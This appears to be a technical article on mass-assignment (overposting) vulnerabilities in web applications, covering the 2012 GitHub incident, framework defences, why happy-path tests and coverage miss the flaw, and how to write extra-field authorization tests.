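# Why functional tests miss overposting, and whether AI models write the tests that catch it

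## How extra fields in a request reach the database

Overposting, or mass assignment, is a security flaw in which a web application saves every field that a client sends, including fields the client has no right to set. For example, someone editing their profile could add a field to the request that makes their account an administrator's. Programmers have known about the flaw since at least 2008, and the major web frameworks now offer defences against it. It is still useful for studying software testing because code with the flaw does everything its feature description asks, so a profile page still saves a new display name correctly. AI models now write a growing share of application code, and often its tests, so it matters whether those tests would expose such a flaw.

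### From request to database row

A web application runs on a server and waits for requests. Each request comes from a client, usually a browser or a phone app, and often carries a body with data in it. Many applications use JSON for the body, a text format that pairs field names with values:

```json
{"display_name": "Ana", "bio": "Gardener in Porto"}
```

A request handler is the server code that receives one kind of web request, acts on it and returns a response. The request body does not necessarily come from the application's own form, because anyone can use a simple command-line tool to send a handwritten body with any field names.

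The data usually ends up in a relational database, which stores it in tables of rows and columns. Most handlers use an object-relational mapper instead of containing database commands themselves. This library presents each row as an object in the programming language, with one attribute for each column. When the handler changes `user.bio` and calls a save function, the library sends the matching command to the database.

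The application then has to copy the values from the request into the object. Frameworks automate this because writing the code by hand is tedious and error-prone, according to *Model Binding in ASP.NET Core*, Microsoft's guide to its own web framework. For form data, ASP.NET Core creates an object of the class that the handler expects, then looks for a value in the request with a name matching each public property and fills the property in. The class therefore determines which fields a request can set. If the class mirrors a database table, a client can set every column, including those the web form doesn't show. *Testing for Mass Assignment* (2023), Y-Security's copy of a chapter from the testing guide of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for application security, calls this automatic copying autobinding.

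### A profile update with one field too many

Suppose an application keeps its accounts in a `users` table with eight columns. Users may edit three of them on a profile page.

| Column | What it holds | Who may set it |
|---|---|---|
| `display_name` | The name other people see | The user |
| `bio` | A short self-description | The user |
| `email` | A contact address | The user |
| `id` | The number that identifies the row | The database |
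| `role` | "member" or "admin" | An administrator |
| `credit_balance` | Prepaid credit | The payment code |
| `tenant_id` | The customer organisation to which the account belongs | The sign-up code |
| `email_verified` | Whether the user has confirmed the address | The confirmation code |

For an ordinary user, the last five are protected fields, meaning stored fields that the caller has no right to set. Whether a field is protected depends on the caller, since an administrator may change someone's `role`. Y-Security's copy of the OWASP chapter separates permission-related properties, which only privileged users should set, from process-dependent ones, which the application itself should set after some process is complete. In the `users` table, `role` is permission-related, while `credit_balance` and `email_verified` are process-dependent.

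Here is a handler for the profile page, in simplified Python, that saves the whole body:

```python
# The vulnerable handler
def update_profile(request):
    user = User.get(request.session["user_id"])
    for field, value in request.json.items():
        setattr(user, field, value)
    user.save()
    return public_profile(user)
```

The first line of the function loads the row of whoever has logged in. The loop takes each field in the body and sets the attribute of the same name. The last line returns a response with the three editable fields. A safer version differs by one condition and the list it consults:

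```python
# The allowlist handler
EDITABLE = {"display_name", "bio", "email"}

def update_profile(request):
    user = User.get(request.session["user_id"])
    for field, value in request.json.items():
        if field in EDITABLE:
            setattr(user, field, value)
    user.save()
    return public_profile(user)
```

An allowlist is an explicit list of the fields a handler accepts from the client. A handler can drop or refuse all other fields, and this one drops them.

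Now user 42, an ordinary member, sends this body:

```json
{"display_name": "Ana", "role": "admin"}
```

In the vulnerable handler, the loop runs twice, setting `user.display_name` to "Ana" and then `user.role` to "admin". The mapper detects both changes and sends the database a command equivalent to `UPDATE users SET display_name = 'Ana', role = 'admin' WHERE id = 42`. On the next request that needs administrator rights, the application reads "admin" from the row and grants user 42 access. In the allowlist handler, the loop also runs twice, but `role` fails the condition, so the command changes only `display_name`. Both handlers return the same response because `public_profile` omits `role`.

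Later checks would not normally stop the first command. "admin" is a valid value for the column, so a check on the data's type or range accepts it. Applications also tend to connect to their database through a single account that can write to every column, so the database cannot distinguish an administrator's change from a member's.

The pattern is common enough that vendors warn their developers about it. Adobe's *Mass assignment* gives nearly the same example, in which users should be able to edit only their first and last names. The code uses the login to find the right user, but then passes all the posted data to the user object and writes the result to the table.

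### Names and classification

The flaw has several names because each programming community met it in its own tools. "Mass assignment" was originally the name of a feature that sets many attributes of an object at once in Ruby on Rails, a web framework for the Ruby language. Users of ASP.NET MVC and Spring MVC, a Java framework, usually call the flaw "autobinding", though Microsoft uses "overposting" in its documentation. MITRE's *CWE-915* groups these names under one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers any product that accepts input specifying several attributes of an object and does not properly control which of them the input can change. MITRE's list of real cases includes an e-commerce product that let attackers skip the payment step and, more recently, a large language model application that let a request change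 a sensitive variable.

OWASP's general Top Ten lists for 2021 and 2025 place the flaw, CWE-915, under software and data integrity failures. Its separate list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, treats it as an authorization failure. The 2023 edition of that list merged mass assignment with "excessive data exposure", which means returning more data than the client needs, to form API3:2023, Broken Object Property Level Authorization. According to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, both arise because the application does not check authorization for each property of an object. The guide *API 03:2023* describes one API that returns whole objects as the database stores them and relies on the client to hide the sensitive parts, and another that turns whatever it receives into an object and stores it. The first mistake makes the second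 easier to exploit, because a client that receives `"role": "member"` in a response learns the name of the field to send back.

The authorization view is more useful for testing because a test can check whether a given caller may set a given field. It also separates overposting from the better-known API1:2023, Broken Object Level Authorization, which concerns access to somebody else's record. Palo Alto Networks describes an attacker who changes an object identifier in a request and reaches data that belongs to another user or organisation. If user 42 could edit user 43's profile by changing a number in the address, that would be API1. In the running example, user 42 edits only row 42, which is allowed, but sets a column in that row that they should not be able to set. WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10* refers developers to different sections of its coding guide for the two problems.

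The vulnerable handler above takes the user's ID from the login session, so nobody can use it to open another person's row. However, it still lets users change fields in their own row that they shouldn't be able to change.

### The GitHub incident

The most famous case of overposting happened in March 2012 at GitHub, which ran on Rails and hosted the Rails project's own code. At the time, Rails let a request update any attribute of a record by default. Developers could restrict this for a class of records with an allowlist (`attr_accessible`) or a denylist (`attr_protected`) of attributes.

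The maintainers knew of the danger. More than two years earlier, Koziarski (2009) had urged developers to use the allowlist, or at least the denylist, in *Hash operations not sufficient to protect data assignment in Active Record*. He described the problem as a matter of documentation and good practice, and the advisory included no change to the framework.

On 1 March 2012 a GitHub user, Egor Homakov, asked the Rails project how it could force developers to protect their sites, and suggested making the allowlist compulsory. He then used the flaw on GitHub itself to post an issue dated to the year 3012. The Rails developer Xavier Noria closed the original request, writing that the consensus favoured the existing default and that "it is your responsibility to secure your application". Two days later Homakov used the same flaw to gain write access to the Rails code and added a file named "hacked"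 (Willis, 2012, *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate*).

According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), the exploit came at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time through the form for updating public keys, the credentials that let people upload code. GitHub rolled out a fix at 9:53. It found three compromised accounts: the Rails account and two that appeared to be proofs of concept. GitHub suspended Homakov, then announced in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) that it had found no malicious intent and had reinstated his account.

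GitHub did not publish the faulty code, but Nixey (2012) reconstructed the likely mechanism in *How Homakov hacked GitHub and how to protect your application*, and Homakov replied underneath that it was a good explanation. Each row in GitHub's table of keys presumably held a key and its owner's `user_id`. Homakov sent an update to a key he already owned and added a `user_id` field set to a Rails team member's ID. The handler saved the added field along with the rest of the update, so GitHub then treated Homakov's key as that member's.

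A reader asked Nixey whether the handler could have prevented this by checking that the right user was making the change. Nixey said no, because the key still belonged to Homakov when the check would have run, and its owner changed only when the update was complete. A correct ownership check would have passed, which shows the practical difference between API1 and API3.

People later argued about whether GitHub's developers or Rails was to blame. The developers already had the protective setting and needed no new version of Rails to use it, which is why they could repair the site in about an hour. Nixey argued that Rails blocked most things until a developer allowed them, but did the reverse here. The record supports Nixey. The 2009 advice was clear and public, yet one of the most experienced Rails teams in the world still left a form unprotected, which suggests that a defence developers must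 remember to turn on will be missing in some places.

### What frameworks changed

Rails changed its default within days. Koziarski committed a setting that made allowlists compulsory, although, as Nixey noted, it applied only to new projects, and existing sites had to adopt it themselves. On 21 March, David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Rails, announced a more thorough redesign in *Strong parameters* (dhh, 2012). It would move the protection out of the model, the class that represents a table, and into the controller, the class that handles requests. A controller can check who the caller is, so it can permit `role` for an administrator and leave it out for a member, which a single list attached to the table cannot easily do.

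The redesign became standard in Rails 4.0. Ruby on Rails' *Strong Parameters* describes the current version, in which passing raw request data straight to a mass-assignment method raises an error. The developer must first name the acceptable fields in an allowlist, with a line such as `params.expect(person: [:name, :age])`. Forgetting the allowlist had no visible effect under the old default, but now it breaks the feature even for honest users, so an ordinary test of the feature would reveal it.

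A setting determines what happens to a field that is missing from the list. According to the instructions for the original plugin, which Human Coders republished, Rails logs such fields during development and testing and silently ignores them elsewhere, but a developer can make it raise an error instead. Schema validators, libraries that compare incoming data with a declared structure, offer a similar choice. Pydantic for Python and Zod for JavaScript drop undeclared keys by default, but a developer can make them reject the input by using `extra="forbid"` in Pydantic or a strict object in Zod. Dropping the keys protects the database only if the handler then saves the validator's output rather than the original request body.

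Django, a Python framework, can generate a web form from a database model. Django's *Creating forms from models* strongly recommends listing every editable field by name and cites the GitHub exploit as a reason. Django once included all fields if the list was missing. Developers must now specify which fields to include, but they can still use two riskier shortcuts: `"__all__"`, which includes every field, and `exclude`, a denylist.

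Both shortcuts go wrong as an application grows. Suppose the `users` table gains a ninth column, `account_type`, to separate free accounts from paid ones. A denylist of the five protected columns was complete when it was written, but it now lets anyone who sends `account_type` set it. An allowlist of three fields needs no change. MITRE also advises developers to prefer allowlists. Some tools check for the risky form automatically. Astral's *django-all-with-model-form (DJ007)* documents one such rule, which flags `"__all__"` in Django forms because it can expose columns added later.

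In ASP.NET, the usual defence is a separate class for input. Lock, who writes about .NET, recommends a dedicated input model with only the properties that the form should set, so the framework has no `IsAdmin` property to fill. A week after the GitHub incident, the programming blog OdeToCode (2012) described several defences, including an interface that lists `FirstName` but omits `IsAdmin`, so that the framework fills in only `FirstName`.

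Microsoft also provides an attribute, `[Bind]`, that lists the permitted properties, but its model binding guide for an older release describes two limits that matter for a handler like the one above. The attribute affects form data but not JSON bodies, so adding it to a JSON profile handler would make the code look protected without protecting it. When someone edits an existing record, the attribute also resets the excluded properties to empty or default values. Microsoft recommends input classes, which it calls view models, to protect against overposting.

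OWASP's verification standard, a checklist for secure applications, requires some such measure at all three of its levels of rigour. Its *5.1.2 Frameworks protect against mass parameter assignment attacks* accepts either protection in the framework or countermeasures in the application. A framework can require that a list exist, but it can't determine whether `role` belongs on it, so catching a wrong entry takes a reviewer or a test. For example, a developer who reuses the administrator page's list for the profile page will satisfy every default described here and still let members promote themselves.

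### Terms for tests

A functional test checks whether a feature works as described. Most are happy-path tests, which send only valid, expected input and check for the expected result. If a profile page is described as "users can update their display name, bio and email", a happy-path test would log in as user 42, send `{"display_name": "Ana"}`, and confirm that the stored name is now "Ana".

A negative authorization test attempts something the caller has no right to do and passes only if the attempt has no effect. For the profile page, it would send the body with `"role": "admin"` and then check that user 42 is still a member.

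Every test also needs an oracle, a check that determines whether the observed behaviour is correct. In the happy-path test, the oracle compares the stored name with "Ana". In the negative authorization test, it compares the stored role with "member". To write that second comparison, the test's author has to know that members may not change their role, a rule that isn't in the feature description. The happy-path test passes on both handlers, but the negative authorization test fails on the vulnerable one.

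## Why functional tests pass on a vulnerable handler

The happy-path test in the profile example passes on both handlers, and so does any other test that sends only fields the user may edit. The two handlers process such requests identically, so adding more of these tests or checking their results more strictly does not expose the vulnerability.

### The handlers agree on every ordinary request

Both handlers load the same row, copy fields into it, save it and return the public profile. They differ only in which fields they copy:

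```text
vulnerable handler:  save(row, body)
allowlist handler:   save(row, body restricted to EDITABLE)
```

Restricting a body to `EDITABLE` removes every field outside the allowlist. A body that contains only `display_name`, `bio` and `email` is therefore unchanged, and both handlers save the same data, return the same response and raise the same errors. The two databases still match when the next request arrives, so the same is true of every later request that contains only these fields. A test limited to such requests could distinguish the two applications only by reading the source code or timing the loop.

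The argument depends on the names of the fields, not their values, so it applies to more than happy-path tests. A tester might send an empty display name, a bio of a million characters, a malformed email address or a request without a login. Any of these may expose some other bug, but both handlers will have it.

Stricter assertions alone would not make such a test fail on the vulnerable handler. *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites* (Marick, Bach and Kaner, 2000) recommends asking whether a test checks the things that an action should not affect. For example, a test that uninstalls a product should confirm that the user's data is still on the disk. A tester following this advice to its limit could compare every column of every table with its expected value after each request. After `{"display_name": "Ana"}`, that test would confirm that user 42 is still a member. This is also true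 under the vulnerable handler, so the test passes.

Strict assertions matter only when the request includes `role`. A test that sends `role` but checks only the display name passes on both handlers, while one that also checks the stored role fails on the vulnerable handler. An extra-field test adds a protected field to an otherwise valid request and checks that the field had no effect.

The same reasoning applies to a handler with a faulty allowlist, which matters because some frameworks now require developers to write one. Suppose a developer adds `role` to the profile page's list by mistake. The correct and faulty handlers both save the three editable fields, and both drop any field on neither list. They behave differently only when a request contains `role`, so a test that sends a made-up field such as `nickname`, or even a protected one such as `credit_balance`, will miss the mistake.

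Functional tests cover few of the possible combinations of fields in a request. The `users` table has eight columns, and a request can include or omit each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 combinations. Only 2^3 = 8 of these, including the empty body, are limited to the three editable fields. A functional suite could send all eight with every possible value and still pass on the vulnerable handler. The other 248 combinations include at least one protected field, and the suite never sends them. Each new protected column doubles the total without adding to the eight, so once `account_type` is added, the suite would cover 8 of 512 combinations.

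Five more tests, instead of 248, would be enough for this handler, each sending a request with one protected field added, because the loop handles each field separately. The added value also has to differ from the stored one, since sending `"role": "member"` for someone who is already a member changes nothing.

### Why coverage looks complete

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, which is the share of the code that runs during the tests. A textbook chapter, *Structural Testing* (2007), defines statement coverage as the number of executed statements divided by the number of statements. Branch coverage is the same fraction for branches, the directions in which a program can continue after each decision. Here are both figures for a single happy-path test that sends `{"display_name": "Ana"}`:

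| | Vulnerable handler | Allowlist handler |
|---|---|---|
| Statements executed | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Branches taken | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |

The vulnerable handler checks only whether the loop has another field to process, and a request with one field produces both outcomes. The allowlist handler also checks whether each field is on the list, and the test never sends one that isn't. The same test therefore has 100% branch coverage on the vulnerable handler and 75% on the allowlist handler.

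To raise branch coverage above 75%, a developer has to send a field that isn't on the allowlist, which is a step towards testing for overposting. But coverage is this low only when the handler already has an allowlist. Even then, the developer could cover the last branch by sending `nickname` without checking what the handler saved.

*Structural Testing* calls this kind of bug a missing path fault, meaning that the program lacks code for something in its specification. The chapter's example is a function that decodes the special characters in web addresses. If the specification also required it to skip control characters, the function would be wrong, but tests designed only to cover its code need not include one. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives a smaller example. A function can return "fatal error", "recoverable error" or "success", but the code that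 calls it treats everything except a fatal error as success. Tests with a fatal error and a success reach 100% coverage. A test with a recoverable error doesn't raise coverage, so it looks redundant, but only that test exposes the bug. A test that sends an extra field to the vulnerable handler looks redundant for the same reason.

More demanding coverage measures have the same limit. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that testing every statement, every condition or even every path through a program is usually not enough to make a test reliable. In the vulnerable handler, paths differ only in how many times the loop runs, so a request with two editable fields takes the same path as one with `display_name` and `role`.

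Coverage also guides some automatic test generators. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, describes three systems in which a language model repeatedly revises its tests using compilation results and coverage. A working happy-path test of the vulnerable handler would already compile and cover all of its code, so neither signal would prompt the model to add `role`.

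### What mutation testing can find

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring whether tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of changed copies on which at least one test fails.

Mutation testing can reveal the missing test on the allowlist handler. Many tools replace a condition with one that is always true. Doing this to `if field in EDITABLE` turns the allowlist handler into the vulnerable one. Every functional test still passes, so the tool reports that the tests didn't detect the change. A developer who looks into it will find that no test covers the allowlist.

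The vulnerable handler has no such condition to change. A tool can delete the line that copies a field, delete the call to `save` or make the function return nothing. A happy-path test that checks both the response and the stored name will fail on each altered copy. So the suite can get a perfect score on the flawed code, even though it would miss a change to the safe code.

Mutation testing assumes that tests able to detect every small change to the code will also detect almost all real faults. In 2000, Marick and colleagues doubted this because of faults of omission, which a programmer fixes by adding code. They thought the method would have "little leverage for code that's not present". They also complained that no commercially relevant tools existed. Such tools now exist, but they do not weaken the objection about missing code.

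A faulty allowlist is a partial exception. Some tools alter text strings, so they might change `"role"` in the list to a meaningless word. No functional test would fail, and the tool would report the entry as untested. The developer would still have to decide whether the entry belongs there. A developer who assumed it did might add a test confirming that a role change succeeds, which would raise the score and leave the flaw in place.

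### Missing code and extra behaviour

Missing code is a common reason for bugs to survive testing. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) examined 200 reports of errors that remained in two military aircraft systems after they entered operation. The largest category was omitted logic ("Code is lacking which should be present"), with 60 errors; the next largest had 23. Many omissions got through even though these were careful projects with large test efforts. The categories overlapped, however, and Glass worked from handwritten problem reports, noting that reviewing the faulty code itself would have been better. The figures also come from aircraft software of the 1970s, so they can't show how common omissions are in web applications.

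Cook, who blogs about mathematics and programming, writes that someone who didn't think to program something is unlikely to think of testing it. Cook suggests having different people write the code and the tests. Whether this would help with overposting depends on where the omission began. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in code, design and requirements. If the requirements state that members can't change their own role and the programmer forgot, a separate tester may well catch the mistake. If the requirements say only that users can update their display name, bio and email, they don't tell the tester or the programmer that the role must be protected.

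According to *Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002), an ordinary bug makes software fail to do something it should do, or do it wrongly, while software with a security bug often does what it should and something else as well. Testers look for missing or incorrect output, so the correct behaviour hides the extra behaviour. *Why Security Testing Is Hard* (Thompson, 2003) makes the same argument.

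Because the profile handler lacks a check, it saves a role as well as a name.

Thompson and Whittaker advise testers to watch for side effects while they verify features. They give the example of a media player that plays every file perfectly but writes an unencrypted copy to the disk. A tester watching the disk would see the copy appear during ordinary playback. Watching the database during an ordinary profile test would not reveal overposting, because the vulnerable handler writes to a protected column only when the request includes a field for that column. Their advice works for side effects of normal use, but detecting overposting also requires an abnormal request.

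### Stating the rule exactly

The vulnerable handler breaks an unstated invariant, a condition that the code must always keep although neither the feature description nor any visible test mentions it. The obvious wording is that a profile update must never change a protected field. That works for `role`, but it is too strict for `email_verified`. When a user enters a new email address, the application should mark it as unconfirmed. Otherwise someone could confirm their own address and then replace it with another person's. A complete profile handler would remember the old address before the loop and add these lines after it:

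```python
if user.email != old_email:
    user.email_verified = False
```

This code correctly changes a protected field. The user is allowed to trigger the change by editing `email`, but not to choose the value of `email_verified`. The rule therefore has to be about what the client's extra fields can influence.

Let `A` be the fields that the caller may set and `P` the protected fields. Write `b|A` for the body `b` with only the fields in `A`, and `after(row, b)` for the row once the handler has processed `b`. The rule is then:

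```text
For every row and every two bodies b1 and b2 from the same caller:
    if    b1|A = b2|A
    then  after(row, b1)|P = after(row, b2)|P
```

Two requests that agree on the allowed fields must leave the protected fields with the same values. If both requests contain the same new email address, both reset `email_verified`, so the correct handler follows the rule. If one also contains `"role": "admin"`, the vulnerable handler produces different roles, which breaks the rule.

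It is enough to compare each request body `b` with `b|A`, its restriction to the allowed fields, and require `after(row, b)|P = after(row, b|A)|P`. Two bodies that agree on the allowed fields have the same restriction, so if each gives the same protected fields as its restriction, they give the same protected fields as each other.

The rule needs an adjustment for handlers that reject a request with extra fields instead of dropping those fields. Suppose user 42 has a confirmed address and sends a new one together with `"role": "admin"`. The handler rejects the request and changes nothing, so `email_verified` stays true. Without the extra field, the handler accepts the request and sets `email_verified` to false. The protected fields differ between the two cases, although the handler is safe. For such a handler, the equality should apply only to requests it accepts, and a rejected request should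 leave the whole row unchanged.

The two-run rule also permits some bad handlers, because it covers only the client's influence over protected fields. A handler that made every user an administrator after any profile update would satisfy it, since the extra fields wouldn't affect the result. So would a handler that saved nothing. A functional test would catch the handler that saves nothing, and a check that `role` stays the same would catch the one that promotes everyone, so both tests are still needed alongside the rule.

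### Comparing two runs

Computer scientists have studied rules of this form since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference. As Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* explain, one group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence would not change what the second group observes. In the profile example, the extra fields correspond to the first group's commands, dropping the fields to deleting those commands, and the protected columns to what the second group observes.

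Noninterference is usually meant to protect confidentiality, however. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes it as a policy that stops the actions of users with high clearance from affecting what users with low clearance can see. The profile rule protects integrity by stopping an ordinary user's input from affecting columns that only trusted code should control. The comparison works the same way in both cases.

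Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They explain that no one can judge noninterference from a single run, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what happens in another run. Suppose a tester sees `email_verified` change from true to false after a request that contained both a new address and `"email_verified": false`. Either the application's own rule or the client's field may have caused the change, and the final row is the same in both cases.

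They also classify access control, the requirement that every operation be within the requester's rights, as a property of single runs. Overposting violates that requirement, but a test that reads only the row before and after the request can need two runs to detect it, because the row doesn't show where each value came from. A log that recorded the origin of each value written to each column would show the violation in one run. One run is also enough for `role`, which no profile update should change. Comparing two runs is most useful for columns like `email_verified`, which some ordinary requests rightly change.

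Two runs are also enough to prove that a handler breaks the rule. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023), which tested C and C++ programs for leaks of secret data, likewise explains that noninterference concerns pairs of runs, so showing a failure takes a pair of tests. A programmer can put both runs into one ordinary test by resetting the row between them. Clarkson and Schneider describe a formal version, self-composition, in which an analyst joins a program to a renamed copy of itself and checks the combination as a single program.

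One passing pair does not prove a handler safe, because the rule covers every pair. Suppose the vulnerable handler resets `email_verified` to false after its loop when the email address changes, as in the code above. A tester compares a request that contains a new email address with the same request plus `"email_verified": true`. The reset overwrites the client's value, so both runs end with false and the handler looks safe. If the tester had started from `{"display_name": "Ana"}` on an account with an unconfirmed address, the handler would have saved the client's `true` and the two runs would have differed.

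Researchers have built separate tests and measures for this kind of rule. *HyperGI* (2021) is a method for repairing programs that leak information. It uses pairs of runs to locate a leak, then uses both those pairs and functional tests to guide the repair. In *Hypertesting of Programs*, Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024) proposed a coverage measure for rules about several runs and found that it correlated with a test's ability to expose violations. Both papers concern flows of information inside programs, so they don't show how well the methods would work on web handlers with overposting.

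Metamorphic testing applies the same idea to everyday software. A tester runs a program on a source input, changes that input to make a follow-up input, and checks a relation between the two results. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way links. Checking that a path is the shortest may be impractical, but swapping the start and end must give a path of the same length. For the profile handler, the source input could be `{"display_name": "Ana"}`, the change could be to add `"role": "admin"`, and the relation would be that both runs leave the protected fields with the same values.

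Their system creates follow-up inputs by altering valid requests as an attacker would, and it can take those requests from existing functional tests. In trials on Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds, and Joomla, a content management system, it found 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities. At most 0.19% of the follow-up inputs caused a false alarm. The trials covered many kinds of vulnerability, so the results support the general approach but don't measure how well it detects overposting.

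The comparison removes the need to calculate the correct value of `email_verified` after every request, but the tester still has to know which fields are protected. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with page access, where a tester needs to know which roles may use which resources but often has no complete list.

### How testing habits keep the extra field out

Common testing tools make a test even less likely to send a protected field. Many teams test through a typed client, a library in which each type of request has its own function with a fixed set of parameters. A test might call `client.update_profile(display_name="Ana")`. If that function has no `role` parameter, passing `role` causes an error before the request is sent. An attacker can send requests without the client, so the error makes the extra-field test harder to write without preventing the attack.

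A typed client often comes from a schema, a machine-readable description of the requests an application accepts. Teams generate tests from the same file. *Mining REST APIs for Potential Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that the attribute an attacker adds should appear in neither the specification nor the documentation. In its example, a task management API lets clients set a title and an assignee, but the `status` column is supposed to be read-only. Tests generated from a schema that lists only the title and assignee will never send `status`.

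A schema can also list too many fields. If a team generates it from the database model, it may include all eight columns of `users` as valid input. Tests generated from that schema might send `role`, but they would count a successful change as correct, so they would pass on the vulnerable handler and fail if somebody fixed it.

Even a test that sends `role` can miss the flaw if it checks only the response, because `public_profile` omits that field. The test has to find the stored value some other way. The omission can also hinder automatic tools. *Automated Black-box Testing of Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs* (2023) describes a tool that compares an API's operations to work out which fields developers meant to be read-only, then tries to set each one. If no operation mentions `role`, the tool can't infer that the field exists, although an attacker could still guess its name.

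In some projects, functional tests actively push the code towards the flaw. Suppose one handler serves both the profile page and an administrator's page for editing accounts. It checks correctly who may open which row, but it has a single allowlist with the three editable fields. The team now adds a functional test that an administrator can change a member's role, and the test fails. There are at least two ways to make it pass:

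| Allowlist in the shared handler | Member changes own name | Administrator changes a member's role | Member sends `"role": "admin"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three editable fields for everyone | Works | Fails | No effect |
| Three editable fields and `role` for everyone | Works | Works | Becomes administrator |
| `role` added only for administrators | Works | Works | No effect |

The functional suite contains the tests in the second and third columns of the table. The original handler, which was secure but lacked a feature, fails the suite, and the other two handlers pass. A developer can make the tests pass by adding one word to the list, whereas the safe version needs a new condition that depends on the caller.

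## How to test that a privileged field is refused

The code for an extra-field test is short. Most of the work is making sure the test would fail on a vulnerable handler, because many unrelated mistakes also leave a protected field unchanged.

### A test for one field

This test checks whether user 42, an ordinary member, can change their own role through the profile page:

```python
def test_member_cannot_set_role():
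    client = login(user_id=42)
    before = read_row("users", 42)
    assert before["role"] == "member"
    assert before["display_name"] != "Ana"

    client.patch("/profile", json={"display_name": "Ana", "role": "admin"})

    after = read_row("users", 42)
    assert after["role"] == before["role"]
    assert after["display_name"] == "Ana"
```

The helper `login` returns a client that sends requests as user 42, and `read_row` fetches a row with a direct database query. `client.patch` sends the JSON exactly as written, using PATCH, the HTTP method for changing part of a record.

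The assertions before the request confirm that both values in the body differ from the stored ones. If the name were already "Ana", the last assertion would pass even if the handler did nothing.

The test fails on the vulnerable handler at `after["role"] == before["role"]` and passes on the allowlist handler. The final assertion checks that the permitted edit took effect, which confirms that the handler processed the request. This check is needed because a server that refused every request would also leave the role unchanged.

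A tester without database access can read the role elsewhere, such as on the page where an administrator views accounts. This works only if the page includes the role and reads its current value from the database. Even a database query can miss the stored value if it goes through the same object-relational mapper as the handler, because the mapper may return an object it still holds in memory.

### The other four fields

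The `users` table has five protected columns, and one test function can cover them all by running once for each:

```python
FORBIDDEN = {
    "id": 43,
    "role": "admin",
    "credit_balance": 5000,
    "tenant_id": 8,
    "email_verified": True,
}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("field, value", FORBIDDEN.items())
def test_member_cannot_set(field, value):
    reset_database()
    client = login(user_id=42)
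    before = read_row("users", 42)
    assert before[field] != value

    client.patch("/profile", json={"display_name": "Ana", field: value})

    after = read_row("users", 42)
    assert after[field] == before[field]
    assert after["display_name"] == "Ana"
```

The `parametrize` line makes pytest, a Python testing library, run the function once for each pair in the list. `reset_database` restores a known starting state, in which user 42 belongs to tenant 7 and has a different name, no credit and an unconfirmed address.

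A single request with all five fields would also expose the vulnerable handler, but it could miss a partly faulty one. Suppose a handler rejects any request that contains `id` but accepts `role`. The combined request fails because of `id`, so the role never changes. Sending the fields one at a time avoids this and identifies the faulty field.

Two of the five need some care. The effect of changing `id` depends on the mapper. In some mappers, `save` writes to whichever row has the object's current ID, so the vulnerable handler would overwrite row 43 with user 42's data and leave row 42 untouched. The check on `id` would then pass, because row 42 still has the ID 42, but the check on the display name would fail, because the new name went to row 43.

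For the `tenant_id` test, tenant 8 has to exist. Databases often reject a reference to a missing row, and that error would look like protection. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of flaws that outside researchers reported to companies, advises testers to set up two accounts that own different objects, because a single account can't confirm that one user can reach another's data. An extra-field test needs only one account, since user 42 edits their own row, but it still needs a second tenant. The study also advises developers to determine ownership from the login session and never from the request body. Under that rule, the profile handler doesn't need a `tenant_id` from the client.

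These five tests cover one handler. The sign-up form, a bulk import and the administrator's page may all write to the same table through separate code, so each needs its own tests.

### Nested objects and different callers

JSON values can themselves contain fields. Suppose the profile page also saves a `preferences` object:

```json
{"display_name": "Ana", "preferences": {"theme": "dark", "beta_access": true}}
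```

Suppose a `preferences` object contains a theme, which users may choose, and `beta_access`, which controls access to unreleased features and which only staff may set. An allowlist that allows all of `preferences` also lets users set `beta_access`. A test that adds protected fields only at the top level will miss this, so the tester has to list paths such as `preferences.beta_access` instead of column names. For a list of objects, the tester should add the protected field to an object inside the list.

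When permissions depend on the caller, each combination of caller and column has its own expected result. Three kinds of caller (a member, an administrator of one tenant and an administrator of the whole site) and eight columns make 24 combinations. Some of these requests should succeed. A site administrator should be able to change a member's role, and a suite that checked only refusals would pass even if the handler refused that change. The rule may also depend on the value, for instance if a tenant's administrator can make someone an editor but not a site administrator.

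Administrators' requests are also a good source of parameters to test. Y-Security's copy of the OWASP chapter suggests comparing the requests that users with different privileges send, then sending an administrator's extra parameters as an ordinary or anonymous user.

### Passing on a vulnerable handler

An extra-field test passes when the protected field stays unchanged, so almost any mistake in the test makes it pass. If the field name is misspelt, the test would pass for years, whereas a happy-path test with the same mistake would normally fail on its first run.

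The server may refuse the request for an unrelated reason. The login may have expired, or the body may lack a security token that the page's own form includes. The display-name assertion catches these cases when the handler is supposed to ignore extra fields. It can't do so when the handler is supposed to reject them, because then the name should stay the same as well. The test for such a handler needs a control, which is an ordinary request that must succeed:

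```python
def test_profile_rejects_role():
    reset_database()
    client = login(user_id=42)
    control = client.patch("/profile", json={"display_name": "Ana"})
    assert control.status_code == 200

    before = read_row("users", 42)
    attack = client.patch("/profile", json={"display_name": "Bea", "role": "admin"})
    assert attack.status_code == 400
    assert read_row("users", 42) == before
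```

The control request shows that the login, the address and the body format all work. The second request differs only in the new name and the extra field, and "Bea" is as valid a name as "Ana". The extra field is therefore the likely reason for the refusal, and an error message that names `role` would confirm this.

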